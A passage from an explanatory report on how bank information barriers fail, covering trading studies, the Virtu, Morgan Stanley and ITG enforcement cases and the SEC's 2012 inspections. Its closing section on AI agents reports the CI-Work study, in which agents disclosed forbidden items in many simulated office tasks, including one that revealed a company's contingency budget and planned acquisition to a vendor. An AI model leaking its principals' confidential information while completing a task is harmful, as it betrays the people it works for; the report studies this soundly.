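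*Clients' Connections* (Kondor and Pintér, 2022), which covers trading in British government bonds from 2011 to 2017, helps a little because it falls between the two. Secrets about government bonds, like secrets about currencies, are mostly about who is buying and selling and not about a company. Kondor and Pintér found that funds made more money when their affiliated dealer did more of its business with well-connected clients, who tend to be better informed. The dealer probably passed on what it learned from these clients to its own bank's funds. Lee and colleagues looked for the same kind of leak and didn't find it.

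If that reading is right, the kind of secret can't be the whole explanation, because barriers in Britain leaked this kind of secret before 2018. An improvement over time becomes more likely, as does a difference between countries or between bond and currency desks. One intermediate study isn't enough to decide among these explanations. That study also used a different method, without the comparison to unrelated firms that makes the shekel result convincing.

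A sensitive test found no barrier failure in the shekel market, while the German evidence is hard to explain without one. Barriers therefore neither always fail nor always hold, but the existing data don't yet show how much of the difference between the two results is due to time, to the absence of shared risk managers or to the bank's funds having less to gain.

German trading reports from after 2018 would distinguish between some of these explanations. If American enforcement explains the difference, signs of informed trading should have faded at German banks with large American businesses and persisted at the others. If shared risk management explains it, the signs should have persisted at both groups, because the rules that require it are still in force.

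## What enforcement cases and inspections found

Unlike the studies of shekel and German share trading, enforcement cases and inspections can draw on evidence from inside a bank. Regulators can read messages, question staff and check who had access to which files, so they can sometimes establish which part of a barrier failed. But an enforcement case starts only after somebody has noticed a problem, and inspectors mostly describe a firm's controls without establishing whether any confidential information leaked.

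### A database that almost anyone could open

Virtu Americas, a New York broker-dealer, ran two businesses that it claimed to keep apart. One carried out orders for large institutions, and the other traded with the firm's own money. In a lawsuit, the SEC (2023) alleged that from about January 2018 to early April 2019 practically anyone at the firm and its affiliates, including the proprietary traders, could open a database of every trade the firm had carried out for customers. According to the complaint, they needed only one of two generic usernames and passwords, which staff shared freely.

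The database held each customer's name, the security, whether the customer bought or sold, the price and the volume. The SEC said these completed trades were still useful to a trader because a large institution often spreads an order over several days. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 3 million shares of Orrin, the invented takeover target, and sells 600,000 on Monday. Other traders can see that many Orrin shares changed hands, but not that a single fund sold them. A trader who opens the database that evening learns that one large customer is selling and will probably continue. He can sell Orrin shares on Tuesday before the fund does. If this lowers the price by 5 cents, the fund receives $120,000 less for its remaining 2.4 million shares.

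According to the SEC, Virtu told customers that only employees who needed their data could see it, sometimes after the customers had asked about this. In *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025), the law firm Alston & Bird advises investment managers to check their brokers' information barriers. That is sensible, but a customer who checks by asking relies on the broker to answer accurately.

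The SEC did not accuse any Virtu trader of using the data, but that is weak evidence that none did. According to the trade newspaper Investment Executive, the SEC also alleged that the firm had not tracked who opened the database, so it could not determine whether traders had used it.

Trading records could partly make up for the missing access log. A researcher could test whether Virtu's own traders did unusually well in the days after a customer's large order, and whether that advantage disappeared when the firm closed the gap in April 2019. Fifteen months of institutional orders would provide plenty of events to study. A comparison group would be harder to find, because Virtu also handled about a quarter of American retail investors' market orders, which may have given its traders a legitimate advantage over outside traders.

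Virtu disputed how serious the problem was. In Global Trading's *Virtu comes out swinging against the SEC*, a spokesperson describes possible weaknesses in back-office systems that "theoretically could allow certain users access" beyond what the firm's policies permitted. Virtu has also said that it reported the problem to the SEC in 2019, and that the problem coincided with moving a newly acquired business into the database, according to a Reuters report carried by KELO-FM. This is a believable account of how a barrier weakens without anybody deciding to let the traders in, but it doesn't explain the delay that the SEC alleged. According to Alston & Bird, Virtu had identified deficiencies in August 2018 and took until April 2019 to fix them.

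The lawsuit could have clarified how bad a barrier must be to break the law. Section 15(g), which requires policies "reasonably designed" to prevent misuse, was 36 years old when lawyers for both sides agreed at an August 2024 hearing that no earlier court decision had addressed the issue, according to National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025). The judge refused to dismiss the case. He wanted the two sides to exchange evidence on whether the safeguards were reasonable, according to Scharf's *Virtu Financial Can't Cut Down SEC's Information Security Suit* (2024).

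The parties settled before any court answered that question. The SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025), a notice of the final judgment, gives the terms. Virtu Americas neither admitted nor denied the allegations, agreed to a court order not to violate Section 15(g) and paid $2.5 million. The SEC dropped its other claims, including all those against the parent company and the fraud claims over what Virtu had told customers, which had already survived a motion to dismiss.

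The details of the case therefore remain allegations, but the claim that too many people could open the database is less doubtful, because Virtu itself reported that possibility.

### Leaks by the people who were supposed to know

The Morgan Stanley case is better evidence because the bank admitted the facts. In the *Non-Prosecution Agreement with Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2024), the bank accepted a long statement of what two employees had done, and prosecutors agreed not to charge the bank.

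The case concerns block trades, which are private sales of large numbers of shares. Suppose an investment firm owns 10 million Orrin shares, which trade at $20. Selling them all on the exchange would push the price down, so the firm can instead sell them to a bank at $19.40 after the market closes, and the bank can resell them to investors at $19.60. The bank makes $2 million if it finds buyers at that price, and may lose money if it doesn't. News of a coming block trade is valuable because the share price usually falls when so many shares come up for sale.

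Between 2018 and August 2021, the head of Morgan Stanley's block desk and a senior colleague reduced the bank's risk on 16 block trades by telling favoured hedge funds about the sales in advance. They passed on the size, timing and likely price, and sometimes advised the funds how to trade. The funds mostly sold the stock short, meaning they sold borrowed shares and would later have to buy shares to return. The desk promised them enough shares from the block to return what they had borrowed.

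The funds could sell short at the market price and then buy shares from the block at a discount. With buyers lined up, the desk could bid for the block with more confidence. The sellers bore the cost, because the funds' short sales tended to lower the day's closing price, and banks generally price a block at a discount to that price. Morgan Stanley made more than $72 million on the 16 trades and later paid $64 million in restitution to some of the sellers.

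Morgan Stanley's statement describes one case in detail. On 17 May 2021 the head of the desk told a hedge fund's founder that somebody wanted to sell about 10 million shares of Star Bulk Carriers, a shipping company. The fund had never traded the stock. Over four days it sold about 1.2 million shares short, and on the last day the price fell 6.8 per cent while similar companies' shares held steady. The seller, who had insisted on confidentiality, called off the sale and asked whether Morgan Stanley had leaked it. The head of the desk said no. The price recovered, the sale went ahead the following week, and the fund received 2 million of the shares.

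In June the seller returned with a second block. It brought up the May price fall, and the bank's staff promised to handle the sale "the right way". The head of the desk told the fund about this block too, 26 minutes before his scheduled call with the seller. Tuch argued that clients tolerate leaky barriers partly because leaks are hard to prove. This seller suspected a leak and asked someone in a position to know, but still used the bank again.

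In 2012, some firms already looked for warning signs like a fund suddenly selling a million shares of a company it had never traded. But a bank can check only the accounts it can see, and a hedge fund can place its short sales through another broker.

Tips like these would also have been hard to catch by searching messages. In June 2018 a seller emailed the desk about 10 million shares of Canada Goose, which makes winter coats. Under the email's terms, anyone who opened the documents agreed to keep the sale confidential. Thirty-five minutes later a hedge fund trader phoned the desk's senior employee to ask what he should be focusing on, and the employee replied by asking how his store of "cold weather jackets" was. Before the market closed, the trader had bet against about 200,000 shares. He made roughly $760,000, though another bank handled the block. This call was on the fund's recorded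 line. Morgan Stanley did not record most of the other calls that prosecutors described, and the government obtained them during its investigation.

Morgan Stanley had advertised its information barrier to sellers as protection against leaks of this kind. One of its bankers wrote to a seller that it was the only firm to price and size blocks "fully on the private side", and that competitors brought traders over the wall, "which leads to leaks". The desk did sit on the private side, but the barrier separated it from the bank's own traders, and the two employees were phoning people outside the bank. A bank that wants to consult a hedge fund should first bring it across the wall formally, which stops it from trading. The two employees never did this before sharing the details of the 16 blocks.

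The people who passed on the secret were entitled to have it, as in the leaks that researchers suspect among target companies' merger advisers and currency dealers.

The bank also failed to enforce the barrier inside the firm. In its *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings against Morgan Stanley*, the SEC (2024) found that the desk had passed information about some blocks to the Institutional Equity Division, a trading division on the public side. The division had placed trades while the desk was still negotiating with sellers. Because the bank had not enforced the barrier, it could not properly examine whether those trades came from the desk's information. Virtu's gap in controls had likewise left it without the means to determine the resulting harm.

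In August 2021, the head of the desk told a colleague on the public side that certain investors needed shares from an upcoming block trade to cover their short positions. The colleague was astonished and asked how these investors were ready for every such trade. The head of the desk blamed another bank.

In the non-prosecution agreement, the bank admitted two broader weaknesses in its controls:

- Its bankers often promised sellers complete confidentiality, but the bank had no system for recording these promises or for making sure that the desk knew about them.
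- It did not check whether the desk obeyed Rule 144, which, for certain shares held by company insiders, restricts a bank from looking for buyers before the sale. Employees signed letters certifying that the bank had complied, on the assumption that their colleagues had. The supervisor of the head of the desk was among those who didn't know the restriction or misunderstood it.

Despite these admissions, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York gave the bank credit for having had an "effective compliance and ethics program", a category in the federal sentencing guidelines, when the leaks happened. The credit lowered the guidelines' minimum fine from $65 million to $26 million, which prosecutors then reduced to $16.9 million. Some credit is defensible, since the two employees had received training that clearly prohibited what they did. But the credit does not show that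 the barrier worked.

Morgan Stanley agreed to pay the SEC about $249 million, made up of $138 million in profits, $28 million in interest and an $83 million penalty. Its payments to prosecutors counted towards much of this. The head of the desk paid $250,000 and received industry bans. The bank had not reported the leaks to prosecutors, and it tightened its rules after learning of their investigation. Staff now need advance approval to discuss a particular company's shares once talks with a seller have begun.

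### A hidden trading desk and a word with the analysts

A third case, unlike Virtu's, includes proof of misuse. Investment Technology Group (ITG) ran a dark pool, a private market where institutions can trade without displaying their orders. In 2015 the SEC fined it $20.3 million, partly for running an undisclosed proprietary trading desk that used confidential information about customers. Global Trading mentions the case because Virtu bought ITG in 2019.

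ITG paid about eight times as much as Virtu, and Morgan Stanley about a hundred times as much. The firms differed in many ways, and ITG's fine also covered other conduct. But the pattern is what we would expect if the size of a settlement depended more on proof that somebody used the information than on how many people could see it. That would give firms less reason to keep good access logs, which might supply the proof. However, a firm can also use its logs to clear itself by showing that no trader opened the database, which Virtu could not do.

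FINRA brought a much smaller case in which the problem was investment bankers' influence over research analysts. Findknowdo's *Broker-Dealer Settles FINRA Charges for Violations of Research Rules* describes a firm that had no information barrier between the two groups. The bankers suggested that the analysts help them win clients. An analyst trying to win a company's business has a reason to write favorably about it, and investors reading the research may not know this. The firm paid $100,000. This kind of harm doesn't require a leak, so a study of trading before announcements would not detect it.

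### The 2012 inspections

The broadest official review of ordinary barriers is still the report that SEC examiners published in September 2012. Shearman & Sterling (2012) called it the SEC's first comprehensive statement of its views on the subject in more than two decades. The SEC examined six of the largest brokerage firms, and the New York Stock Exchange and FINRA examined 13 others, some of them small firms that specialised in selling public companies' shares privately. The report has no legal force, though Shearman & Sterling warned that later examiners might treat it as a standard.

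The examiners' first concern was the significant amount of informal, undocumented contact between people who held secrets and people who might profit from them (SEC, 2012). Firms considered these contacts, some internal and some with outsiders, too numerous to record, so they told staff what not to discuss and relied on them to report their own slips. Proskauer notes that the lack of records makes a disclosure difficult to trace, whether accidental or deliberate. In the invented takeover, the bank could not tell whether its food-company trader had guessed well or heard something in the lift. Many real firms would have had the same doubt about ordinary meetings.

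Some firms kept no record when senior executives "above the wall" received confidential information, and did not monitor or restrict these executives, though many of them also managed sales and trading. The examiners worried that such an executive might misuse the information. An executive could also leak it unintentionally by steering the desks he manages, much as German risk managers may have done through trading limits.

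Many firms were slow to start monitoring trades. A control room can review trading in Orrin only after the bankers tell it about Halden's plan, and the examiners found significant delays. Pinedo's *Good Walls, Better Compliance*, a law firm's summary, reports that some firms would not add a company to a monitoring list until the client had formally hired them. Halden's first call gives the bank a secret worth $7 a share, but the engagement letter may come weeks later, and nobody at such a firm would review purchases of Orrin made in the meantime. Other firms stopped monitoring a company when its deal became public, though their bankers were still working on the deal and might still be learning secrets.

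The control room must also decide whether a secret is material, and some firms kept no record of which deals they judged immaterial or why. Without these records, an examiner can't tell whether the judgements were reasonable. The examiners warned against treating whole categories of deal as immaterial, such as all bond offerings by financially strong companies.

Most of the firms had gaps in the trading they reviewed. Some did not look at trades by institutional customers, retail customers or affiliated asset managers. Researchers have found signs of leaks in such trades. Mooney found advising banks' own mutual funds buying ahead of mergers, and Tang and Jegadeesh found the target adviser's brokerage customers doing the same. A firm that reviewed only its own desks and its employees' accounts might miss these leaks and honestly report that it had found nothing.

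Some firms also reviewed trading only when the secret came from the investment bank. But employees learn secrets elsewhere too, such as on the boards of public companies and on the committees that represent creditors in a bankruptcy.

The examiners described better practice as well as gaps. The table sets the two side by side for some narrower controls.

| Gap at some firms | What the firm could not tell afterwards | Better practice at other firms |
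|---|---|---|
| Records of who had opened a deal's online files lapsed when the deal closed | Who had read the files | Monitoring which employees open confidential electronic files |
| Email reviewers checked names but not contents, or ignored chat rooms | What people had told each other | Making staff mark an email as fit to leave the department |
| Nobody reviewed staff who moved from the private side to the public side | Which secrets they took with them | – |
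| Reviewers wrote only that they had looked at a trade | Why they had thought it innocent | Recording the reason |
| Reviews left out some financial products | Whether anyone had profited through them | Including credit default swaps, loans, warrants and bond options |

Other measures were simple. Some firms switched off autocomplete for email addresses, since it can lead staff to send a merger plan to the wrong person. Others checked key-card records to confirm that only authorised staff could enter sensitive areas. At some firms, however, the private side sat behind glass walls that let passers-by see in.

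Two of these findings seem to have anticipated later cases. One concerned chat rooms, where much of the currency-market misconduct that regulators punished in 2014 took place. The other concerned confidentiality agreements made by phone or email. According to Pinedo, none of the 19 firms reported having any way to detect such an agreement if the employee who made it didn't tell the control room. Morgan Stanley's bankers were making unrecorded promises of this kind six years later. The examiners didn't name the firms, so Morgan Stanley may not have been among them, but the weakness was evidently common.

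The examiners judged a practice's effectiveness by its design. They were enforcing a duty to have reasonable policies, and they did not compare how often secrets leaked from firms with and without a given practice. Monitoring who opens a file, which firms often did according to the SEC's summary, seems likely to deter misuse and certainly helps an investigation. But the 2012 report is weak evidence about how much difference it makes.

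The report is also 14 years old. It mostly describes what "some" firms did, so it doesn't show how common each gap was even then. Firms have had time to improve, and many now use software for work that people did by hand in 2012. The Virtu allegations suggest that at least one sizeable firm had not secured a basic database by 2019.

### Which failures get into the record

The failures that regulators uncover are probably unrepresentative, because deliberate, repeated and profitable leaks are more likely to attract attention than small ones. The hedge funds that Morgan Stanley tipped off sold hundreds of thousands of shares at a time, whereas the extra buying that Haselmann and colleagues found in Germany averaged about 3,000 shares for a company with 100 million shares. An investigator looking at any single German trade would have had little reason to open a case.

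Selection also makes enforcement cases a risky guide to which controls work. Suppose half of 100 banks log who opens confidential files. Ten banks in each half have a leak, so logging has no effect on leaks. But logs help investigators, who prove six of the ten leaks at banks that keep them and one of the ten at banks that don't. Six of the seven proven cases then come from banks that kept logs, and a reader who saw only these cases might conclude that logging causes leaks.

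The bias can also run the other way, because a firm can break Section 15(g) without any leak. If regulators charge firms for having no logs, the enforcement record will contain many firms without logs, whether or not they leaked information. Virtu could be an example. Correcting for either bias would require knowing about the controls and the leaks at firms that regulators did not charge. Inspections provide information about controls at a few firms, chosen partly for their size or line of business, and trading studies provide some evidence of leaks, but nobody outside the regulators can match the controls to the leaks.

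Regulators also close many matters without bringing a case. In April 2026 the SEC disclosed its annual number of such closures for the first time. It closed 1,095 matters this way in the 2025 fiscal year and brought 303 new standalone cases, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). These figures cover every kind of securities violation, and many of the closed matters presumably involved no wrongdoing. Even so, the lack of a case against a bank is weak evidence that its barriers worked.

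The SEC's priorities have changed too. It brought 456 enforcement actions in the 2025 fiscal year, reportedly the fewest in about 20 years. Margaret Ryan, who directed the enforcement division until March 2026, said in a speech that violations such as weak internal controls and compliance failures were not necessarily "on par with fraud". Her temporary successor said the division was not looking for cases in which a firm had made an honest mistake, fixed it and helped the investors it harmed.

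The SEC has not abandoned compliance cases. National Law Review points out that it made Virtu pay over its policies while dropping the fraud claims, the opposite of what the speeches would suggest. That outcome may have depended more on how easily the SEC could have proved each claim than on its priorities. Alston & Bird also expects examiners to keep checking access controls in 2026. But firms can now fix many of the faults examiners find without facing a public case, so outsiders may hear less about them.

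In May 2026 the SEC also dropped its policy, in place since 1972, of barring settling firms from publicly denying its allegations. It said it would not enforce such terms in existing settlements either. A firm that settled as Virtu did can now dispute the SEC's account in public, and outsiders will have no court findings to help them judge who is right.

A fall in the number of barrier cases over the next few years would therefore be poor evidence that barriers had improved. Cases like Virtu's, in which the SEC alleges weak controls but no misuse, are likely to become the rarest. The public record would then consist mainly of cases like Morgan Stanley's, which would make deliberate leaks by trusted insiders look like a larger share of the problem than they are.

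## Which design features go with failure

No published study appears to have recorded how a group of banks designed their barriers and then counted how often each design leaked. So "goes with failure" here means only that signs of leaks are more common in banks that have the feature, and a bank that removed it might still leak.

Comparisons within one dataset are the most useful evidence, because the traders being compared share a market, a period and a set of rules. Comparisons over time are weaker, because other things change in the same years. Single enforcement cases are the weakest evidence, because regulators uncover only some of the failures.

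### Whether the leak pays the people who hold the secret

A barrier does little against an adviser or dealer who holds a secret legitimately and would gain by giving it away.

The best evidence on this comes from mergers. Bittner and colleagues found that banks close to the target's adviser bought early, but found no early buying by banks close to the buyer's adviser. Tang and Jegadeesh found much the same among American funds. Both advisers presumably have similar controls, so motive seems to explain the difference, unless the target's adviser has to talk to more people.

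In the shekel study, dealers' clients reacted but the dealers' banks' own funds did not. This contrast is starker but less useful here, because the clients could reward the dealer and also had no barrier separating them from the dealer. Either difference could explain why only the clients reacted.

Haselmann and colleagues found that German lenders bought a borrower's shares most heavily before a merger when the borrower was the target or the seller. Banks have the most to gain from buying the borrower's shares in those deals, but borrowers may also tell their banks about them soonest. The finding therefore doesn't show whether the banks bought more because they had more to gain or because they knew earlier.

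### Functions that see both sides

German banks tended to close positions in a borrower's shares before news from the borrower that would have caused losses on them. This is the evidence that risk managers' trading limits reveal secrets. The pattern was somewhat stronger for larger positions, which a risk manager would be most likely to act on.

Haselmann and colleagues could compare positions but not banks with and without central risk management, because every bank in their sample had it. There is less evidence on senior executives, because nobody seems to have tested whether the desks they manage trade suspiciously well.

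Legal separation doesn't remove the problem if the same people still oversee both companies. Germany's Bank Separation Act moved some trading desks into subsidiaries but left risk management central, and the signs of informed trading didn't visibly change. This evidence is thin because the Act applied only to banks with very large trading businesses, for example those above €100 billion in a year, and Haselmann and colleagues mention no comparison with smaller banks. They do cite an argument from the European Union's expert group on bank structure that a trading subsidiary still benefits from the whole bank's funding costs, so the desk would have had much the same reasons to trade as before.

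The fund studies also suggest that making a fund a separate company is not enough to keep the bank's confidential information from it. Bank-owned funds are legally distinct from the bank in both the American data of Massa and Rehman and the shekel data, but confidential information seems to have reached only the American funds.

### Unrecorded contact and open files

Massa and Rehman's study comes closest to measuring a design feature. The funds that profited from their sister bank's loans were mostly those located close to it, and a bank can choose where its people sit. However, a fund near the bank may also be near the borrower, and its managers could pick up local news without the bank's help. The study's comparison with the funds' other holdings in the same industry only partly answers this objection.

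The SEC's inspectors also worried about undocumented contact, but they had no count of leaks to compare it with. A record of each conversation would probably deter careless remarks. It would do less to prevent deliberate leaks, because an employee who intends to leak can skip the procedure that creates the record, as a Morgan Stanley employee did.

Evidence that open files lead to leaks consists of single cases. The Virtu case combined open access, which makes a leak easier, with the lack of a log, which makes a leak harder to prove. It supports the second point much better than the first, because the SEC never alleged misuse.

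Access controls matter because a trader who can't open a file can't read it. But the leaks that researchers have inferred from trading records look more like the result of talk, favours and trading limits than of people opening files they shouldn't. A bank that only locked its files would probably leave most of these routes open.

### Gaps in monitoring

Signs of leaks have turned up where a control room might not look. Lowry and colleagues found them in options but not in shares. The German banks' informed trades were small, and the banks made none before the biggest news.

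Suppose a control room reviews only purchases of 10,000 or more Orrin shares. A trader with a tip about Halden's bid can buy 9,000 a day for ten days and make $540,000 when the bid lifts the price by $6. The gap in review affects the size of the trades and the chance that someone will notice them, but it didn't cause the leak, because the trader already had the tip.

So monitoring gaps may better explain where leaked information turns up than why it leaks. If a bank extended its review to options, a trader might switch to another product or an outside broker, though each extra step presumably puts some people off. None of these researchers knew what the banks' control rooms were watching.

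### Advisers whose deals leak more

One study comes close to comparing banks with one another. A target's share price usually climbs in the days before its takeover becomes public. In *Do Financial Advisors Matter for M&A Pre-Announcement Returns?*, a working paper from the Centre for Financial Research in Cologne, Betzer, Gider and Limbach (2022) tested whether it climbs more when certain banks are advising. They looked at prices because a banker who tips off a friend leaves nothing in the records of the bank or its clients, but the friend's buying may still move the price. In an earlier study of American insider-trading cases that they cite, tips passed through an average of three links before reaching the investor.

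Betzer and colleagues studied 5,316 bids for American public companies between 1990 and 2014. For each target, they measured how far the shares outperformed a standard prediction over the ten trading days before the announcement. This run-up averaged 4.8 per cent, or 96 cents on an Orrin share at $20. They then grouped the deals by the buyer's lead adviser and controlled for the premium, the size of the deal, published rumours, the industry, the year and the buyer. Controlling for the buyer means comparing deals in which the same company used different advisers, so a buyer's own leaks don't count against its bank.

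The advisers differed by more than chance would explain. Betzer and colleagues randomly reassigned the advisers among the deals 10,000 times. The statistic that measures the differences was 1.74 for the actual assignments, while in the random ones it averaged 1.0 and exceeded 1.3 about one time in 20.

The size of the differences between advisers is harder to estimate. The middle half of the advisers spanned up to 3.9 percentage points, which is nearly the size of the average run-up, but much of that range must be luck. Run-ups have a standard deviation of 17 points across deals, so the observed average for an adviser with 25 deals would typically be about 3 points away from its true average by chance alone.

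A better test is whether an adviser's past run-ups predict its later ones. Betzer and colleagues ranked advisers by their average run-up over two years and followed them for a third. They measured run-ups relative to each share's normal volatility, and the average deal scored 0.51 on this scale. In the third year, the top fifth of advisers scored 0.65 and the bottom fifth 0.45. That gap is very roughly 1.8 percentage points, or 35 cents on an Orrin share. Rankings based on a single year were not reliable predictors.

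### What happened after the SEC charged senior staff

These differences might reflect the deals each adviser attracts. To get better evidence of cause, Betzer and colleagues collected 40 entries for SEC cases against advisers' employees who had traded on takeover secrets. Ten involved senior staff, such as managing directors, and 30 involved only junior staff, such as analysts, interns and typists. The SEC usually starts such investigations because of an outside tip, so the timing of a case should have little to do with the adviser's recent run-ups.

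After a case against senior staff, run-ups on the adviser's later deals fell by 0.365, about 70 per cent of the average. After a case against junior staff, they fell by 0.064, which is indistinguishable from zero. Betzer and colleagues suggest that charges against a managing director do more damage to a bank's reputation and frighten more of its other employees.

They dealt with several objections:

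- The defendants' own trading may have inflated the earlier run-ups, which would make a fall inevitable. Run-ups were indeed higher while the crimes were going on, but after allowing for this the fall was still 0.313.
- The run-ups might already have been falling. When the researchers pretended that each case had happened three, four or five years earlier, they found no significant change.
- The advisers whose senior staff were charged might differ from the rest. Comparing them with advisers that had similar earlier deals gave falls of between 0.326 and 0.524.

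The result is still less secure than it looks. Eight of the ten senior entries date from 2007 to 2010, when the financial crisis was transforming the big Wall Street banks. The method removes the effects of changes common to all advisers in a given year, but not of changes that hit the charged banks hardest. One of the ten entries appears twice, with the same dates and profits, perhaps because it involved two advisers. The margins of error allow for similarities between deals with the same buyer or in the same year, but not between deals with the same adviser. Because so few advisers were affected, the true margins are probably wider.

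The 2022 draft also seems to include a table from another study where the main comparison of advisers should be. The table's heading is about call options, and it covers only 1,539 deals. The shuffling test doesn't match that table. The checks on other measures of the run-up use the full sample, and most of them agree with the main result.

A run-up can also happen without a leak if investors see the takeover coming, and some advisers may specialise in such takeovers. Betzer and colleagues answer that the run-ups were unrelated to the combined gains of buyer and target, which rational investors should be anticipating. They also estimated from published company data that the average future target had only a 5 per cent chance of receiving a bid in the year it did, or about 0.2 per cent in any ten days. But published data reveal little, and investors who follow an industry closely may know much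 more, as with the speculation over Rural Cellular.

The other argument, that run-ups were smaller when the SEC's enforcement budget was larger, is weak. The budget has one value a year and has mostly grown, so anything else that changed steadily over those 25 years would produce a similar pattern.

Even if the fall after senior cases is real, it doesn't show what the banks did. They may have tightened their barriers, or their staff may have become afraid of being next. Tipped investors may also have started buying more than ten days before the news, in which case the measure missed leaks that were still happening. The study is therefore evidence that the threat of punishment matters, but only indirect evidence about barriers.

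Boutiques, which do little except advise on mergers, had about the same run-ups as investment banks and universal banks. A boutique typically has no large trading desk, so if leaks to the adviser's own traders caused most of the run-up, boutiques should have had smaller run-ups. The estimate for boutiques is imprecise, and they could still have a modest advantage, but the result fits the other signs that merger secrets mostly leak through people who talk to outsiders. Advisers based in New York had larger run-ups than advisers elsewhere, and so did the 25 busiest advisers. This is what one would expect if the information spreads through social and business contacts, but it may also reflect the kind of deals that busy New York banks get.

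### The features compared

The table ranks the features by how well the evidence links them to leaks. The ranking is a judgement, and the middle rows could reasonably go in a different order.

| Feature | Kind of evidence | Main comparison | How strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leak profits the people who hold the secret | Contrast within one dataset, found in two countries | Target's advisers and buyer's advisers | Fairly strong |
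| Unrecorded contact | Contrast within one dataset, plus inspections | Funds near the lending bank and funds further away | Moderate |
| Weak expected punishment | Change over time, with a comparison group | Run-ups before and after charges against senior staff | Moderate, from few cases |
| People or functions that see both sides | Contrast within one dataset, but every bank had the feature | Lenders that already held the shares and lenders that did not | Suggestive |
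| Monitoring that misses products or trade sizes | Contrast within one dataset | Options and shares; moderate and very large news | Suggestive, and more about concealment than cause |
| Legal separation with shared central control | Change over time, without a comparison group | German banks before and after the 2013 Act | Weak |
| Open access without logs | Single cases | None | Weak for leaks, good for failed investigations |

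Features often rank low in the table because nobody has been able to study them. Researchers know far more about merger advisers than about access logs, because advisers' identities are public and logs are private. Several features also tend to occur together, so an apparent effect of one could be due to another. For example, a bank that doesn't record contacts may not review options either, and its staff may not expect to be punished.

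### What a tight barrier costs

A bank could stop more leaks by cutting more connections, but some of them are useful. Martin and Chen found that analysts forecast a company's profits more accurately after their own bank had arranged its loan. If the improvement came from the lenders' files, a tighter barrier would have left investors with worse forecasts. Haselmann and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a bank can vouch more credibly for the securities of a company it has lent to.

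*Fire-sales and Information Advantage* (2013), a conference paper, makes a similar case for bank-owned fund managers during the 2008–2009 financial crisis. It argues that they were better informed than other investors, had less reason to join the rush to sell, and so helped to support the prices of foreign shares. This would have benefited everyone who held the shares. But if the managers' information came from confidential files, other investors were entitled not to trade against people who had it. The information could also have come from ordinary research within the group, which a barrier would not block.

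Central oversight has the clearest benefit, because it exists to prevent losses. In the worst quarters in the German data, a bank lost more than €0.58 billion on proprietary trading, over 3 per cent of core capital even for the five largest banks. Haselmann and colleagues also cite a US government review of the six largest American banks from 2006 to 2010, which found that they made modest gains from proprietary trading in normal times and lost almost $16 billion in the crisis. A risk manager who could see only the trading desk would not know that the bank had also lent heavily to the companies whose shares it held.

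The risk managers knew about Orrin's secret product recall, which would take $2 off the share price. They could cut the trading desk's position from 400,000 shares to 100,000 and give the secret away, or ignore a danger they were hired to notice.

The bank could avoid this by setting the limit before anybody has a secret. It could cap its desk at 100,000 shares in every company to which it is a main lender, and leave the cap alone when news arrives. It would lose $200,000 on the recall, the same as with the secret cut, but the traders could learn from the cap only that Orrin was a large borrower, which is much less valuable than knowing about a recall.

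Such a rule stops the desk from holding big positions in borrowers even when it has good reasons to. This might not have mattered much in Germany, since the banks' extra profit on borrowers' shares is what raised suspicion. A market-maker would have more trouble, because it has to buy when customers want to sell. A fixed cap also fails in an emergency. If a very large borrower were about to collapse, the bank's supervisors would want it to cut every exposure it could, whatever the traders might infer.

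Banning proprietary trading, as the Volcker Rule does in the United States, goes further in the same direction. It removes a motive for leaks and much of the risk that needed oversight, so secrecy and safety no longer conflict in that part of the business. The rule's exemptions leave some of the conflict in place.

Neither rule would do much to stop an adviser from tipping off a favoured client. Complete separation, in which the adviser owns no trading business, gives up the benefits of shared information, and the adviser can still tip off outsiders. The boutiques in Betzer and colleagues' data roughly fit this design, and their clients' takeover targets rose in price before the bid announcement about as much as targets in deals with other advisers.

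## Barriers between AI agents

Even a boutique with no trading desk employs people who can pick up a phone. A firm that runs AI agents has more control, because it chooses the tools that each agent gets. An agent without a function for opening the merger files can't open them, whoever asks it to, and it never meets a trader in the lift. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, builds on this difference to argue that developers should organise AI agents as institutions organise people, with separate duties and separate information. The argument about barriers runs as follows:

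1. A barrier between people works only if they comply with it, because anyone who holds a secret can pass it on.
2. An AI agent gets documents only through the functions that its developers provide, so an agent without the right function can't consult a document, whatever its instructions.
3. A barrier made by leaving out the function therefore doesn't depend on compliance, and avoids the failure to which human barriers are prone.

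Waites built a document-writing system on this principle. One agent drafts a text from source documents, and a second, the Corroborator, checks the draft's claims against them. A third, the Critic, judges the writing. It has no function for listing the sources, because a reviewer who knows the evidence exists may forgive a draft that fails to present it. Over 474 tasks, the Corroborator judged 52 per cent of the drafts it reviewed to be fabricated, and the average quality score rose by 79 per cent between the first version and the accepted one.

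These figures suggest that the checking was useful. They don't show whether the barrier helped, because Waites never ran the system without it. Waites presents the results as a reason to run controlled experiments. The system also wrote the paper that describes it, under Waites's direction.

The claim about people is only partly right. Morgan Stanley's block desk ignored the rules, and so would any adviser who passed on a client's takeover plans. But a risk manager who cuts a trading limit is following the rules and may still reveal a secret by doing so. Banks already restrict deal files to named staff, as Waites recommends, and most of the leaks in the trading studies seem to have bypassed those restrictions.

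The evidence from banks most firmly links the failure of information barriers to leaks that earn money for the people who hold the secret. Unlike bankers, AI agents earn no commission, but their training pushes them to complete tasks, and this can also lead them to reveal secrets.

### Telling an agent to keep a secret

The main alternative to an access limit is to give an agent everything and tell it to be discreet. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team mostly from Microsoft, tested how well that works on 125 simulated office tasks. In each task, an agent had to search email, chats, calendars and meeting notes and then write to a named recipient. A typical task had four items the recipient needed and four the recipient should not get. Another language model judged which of these items reached the final message.

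The nine models disclosed at least one forbidden item in 15.8 to 50.9 per cent of tasks. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) describes one of these failures, in which an agent negotiating a software renewal shared sensible details with the vendor, such as current usage. It also revealed the company's contingency budget and a planned acquisition that would increase the number of users. If Halden, the invented bidder, used such an agent, its software supplier might hear about the takeover before Orrin did.

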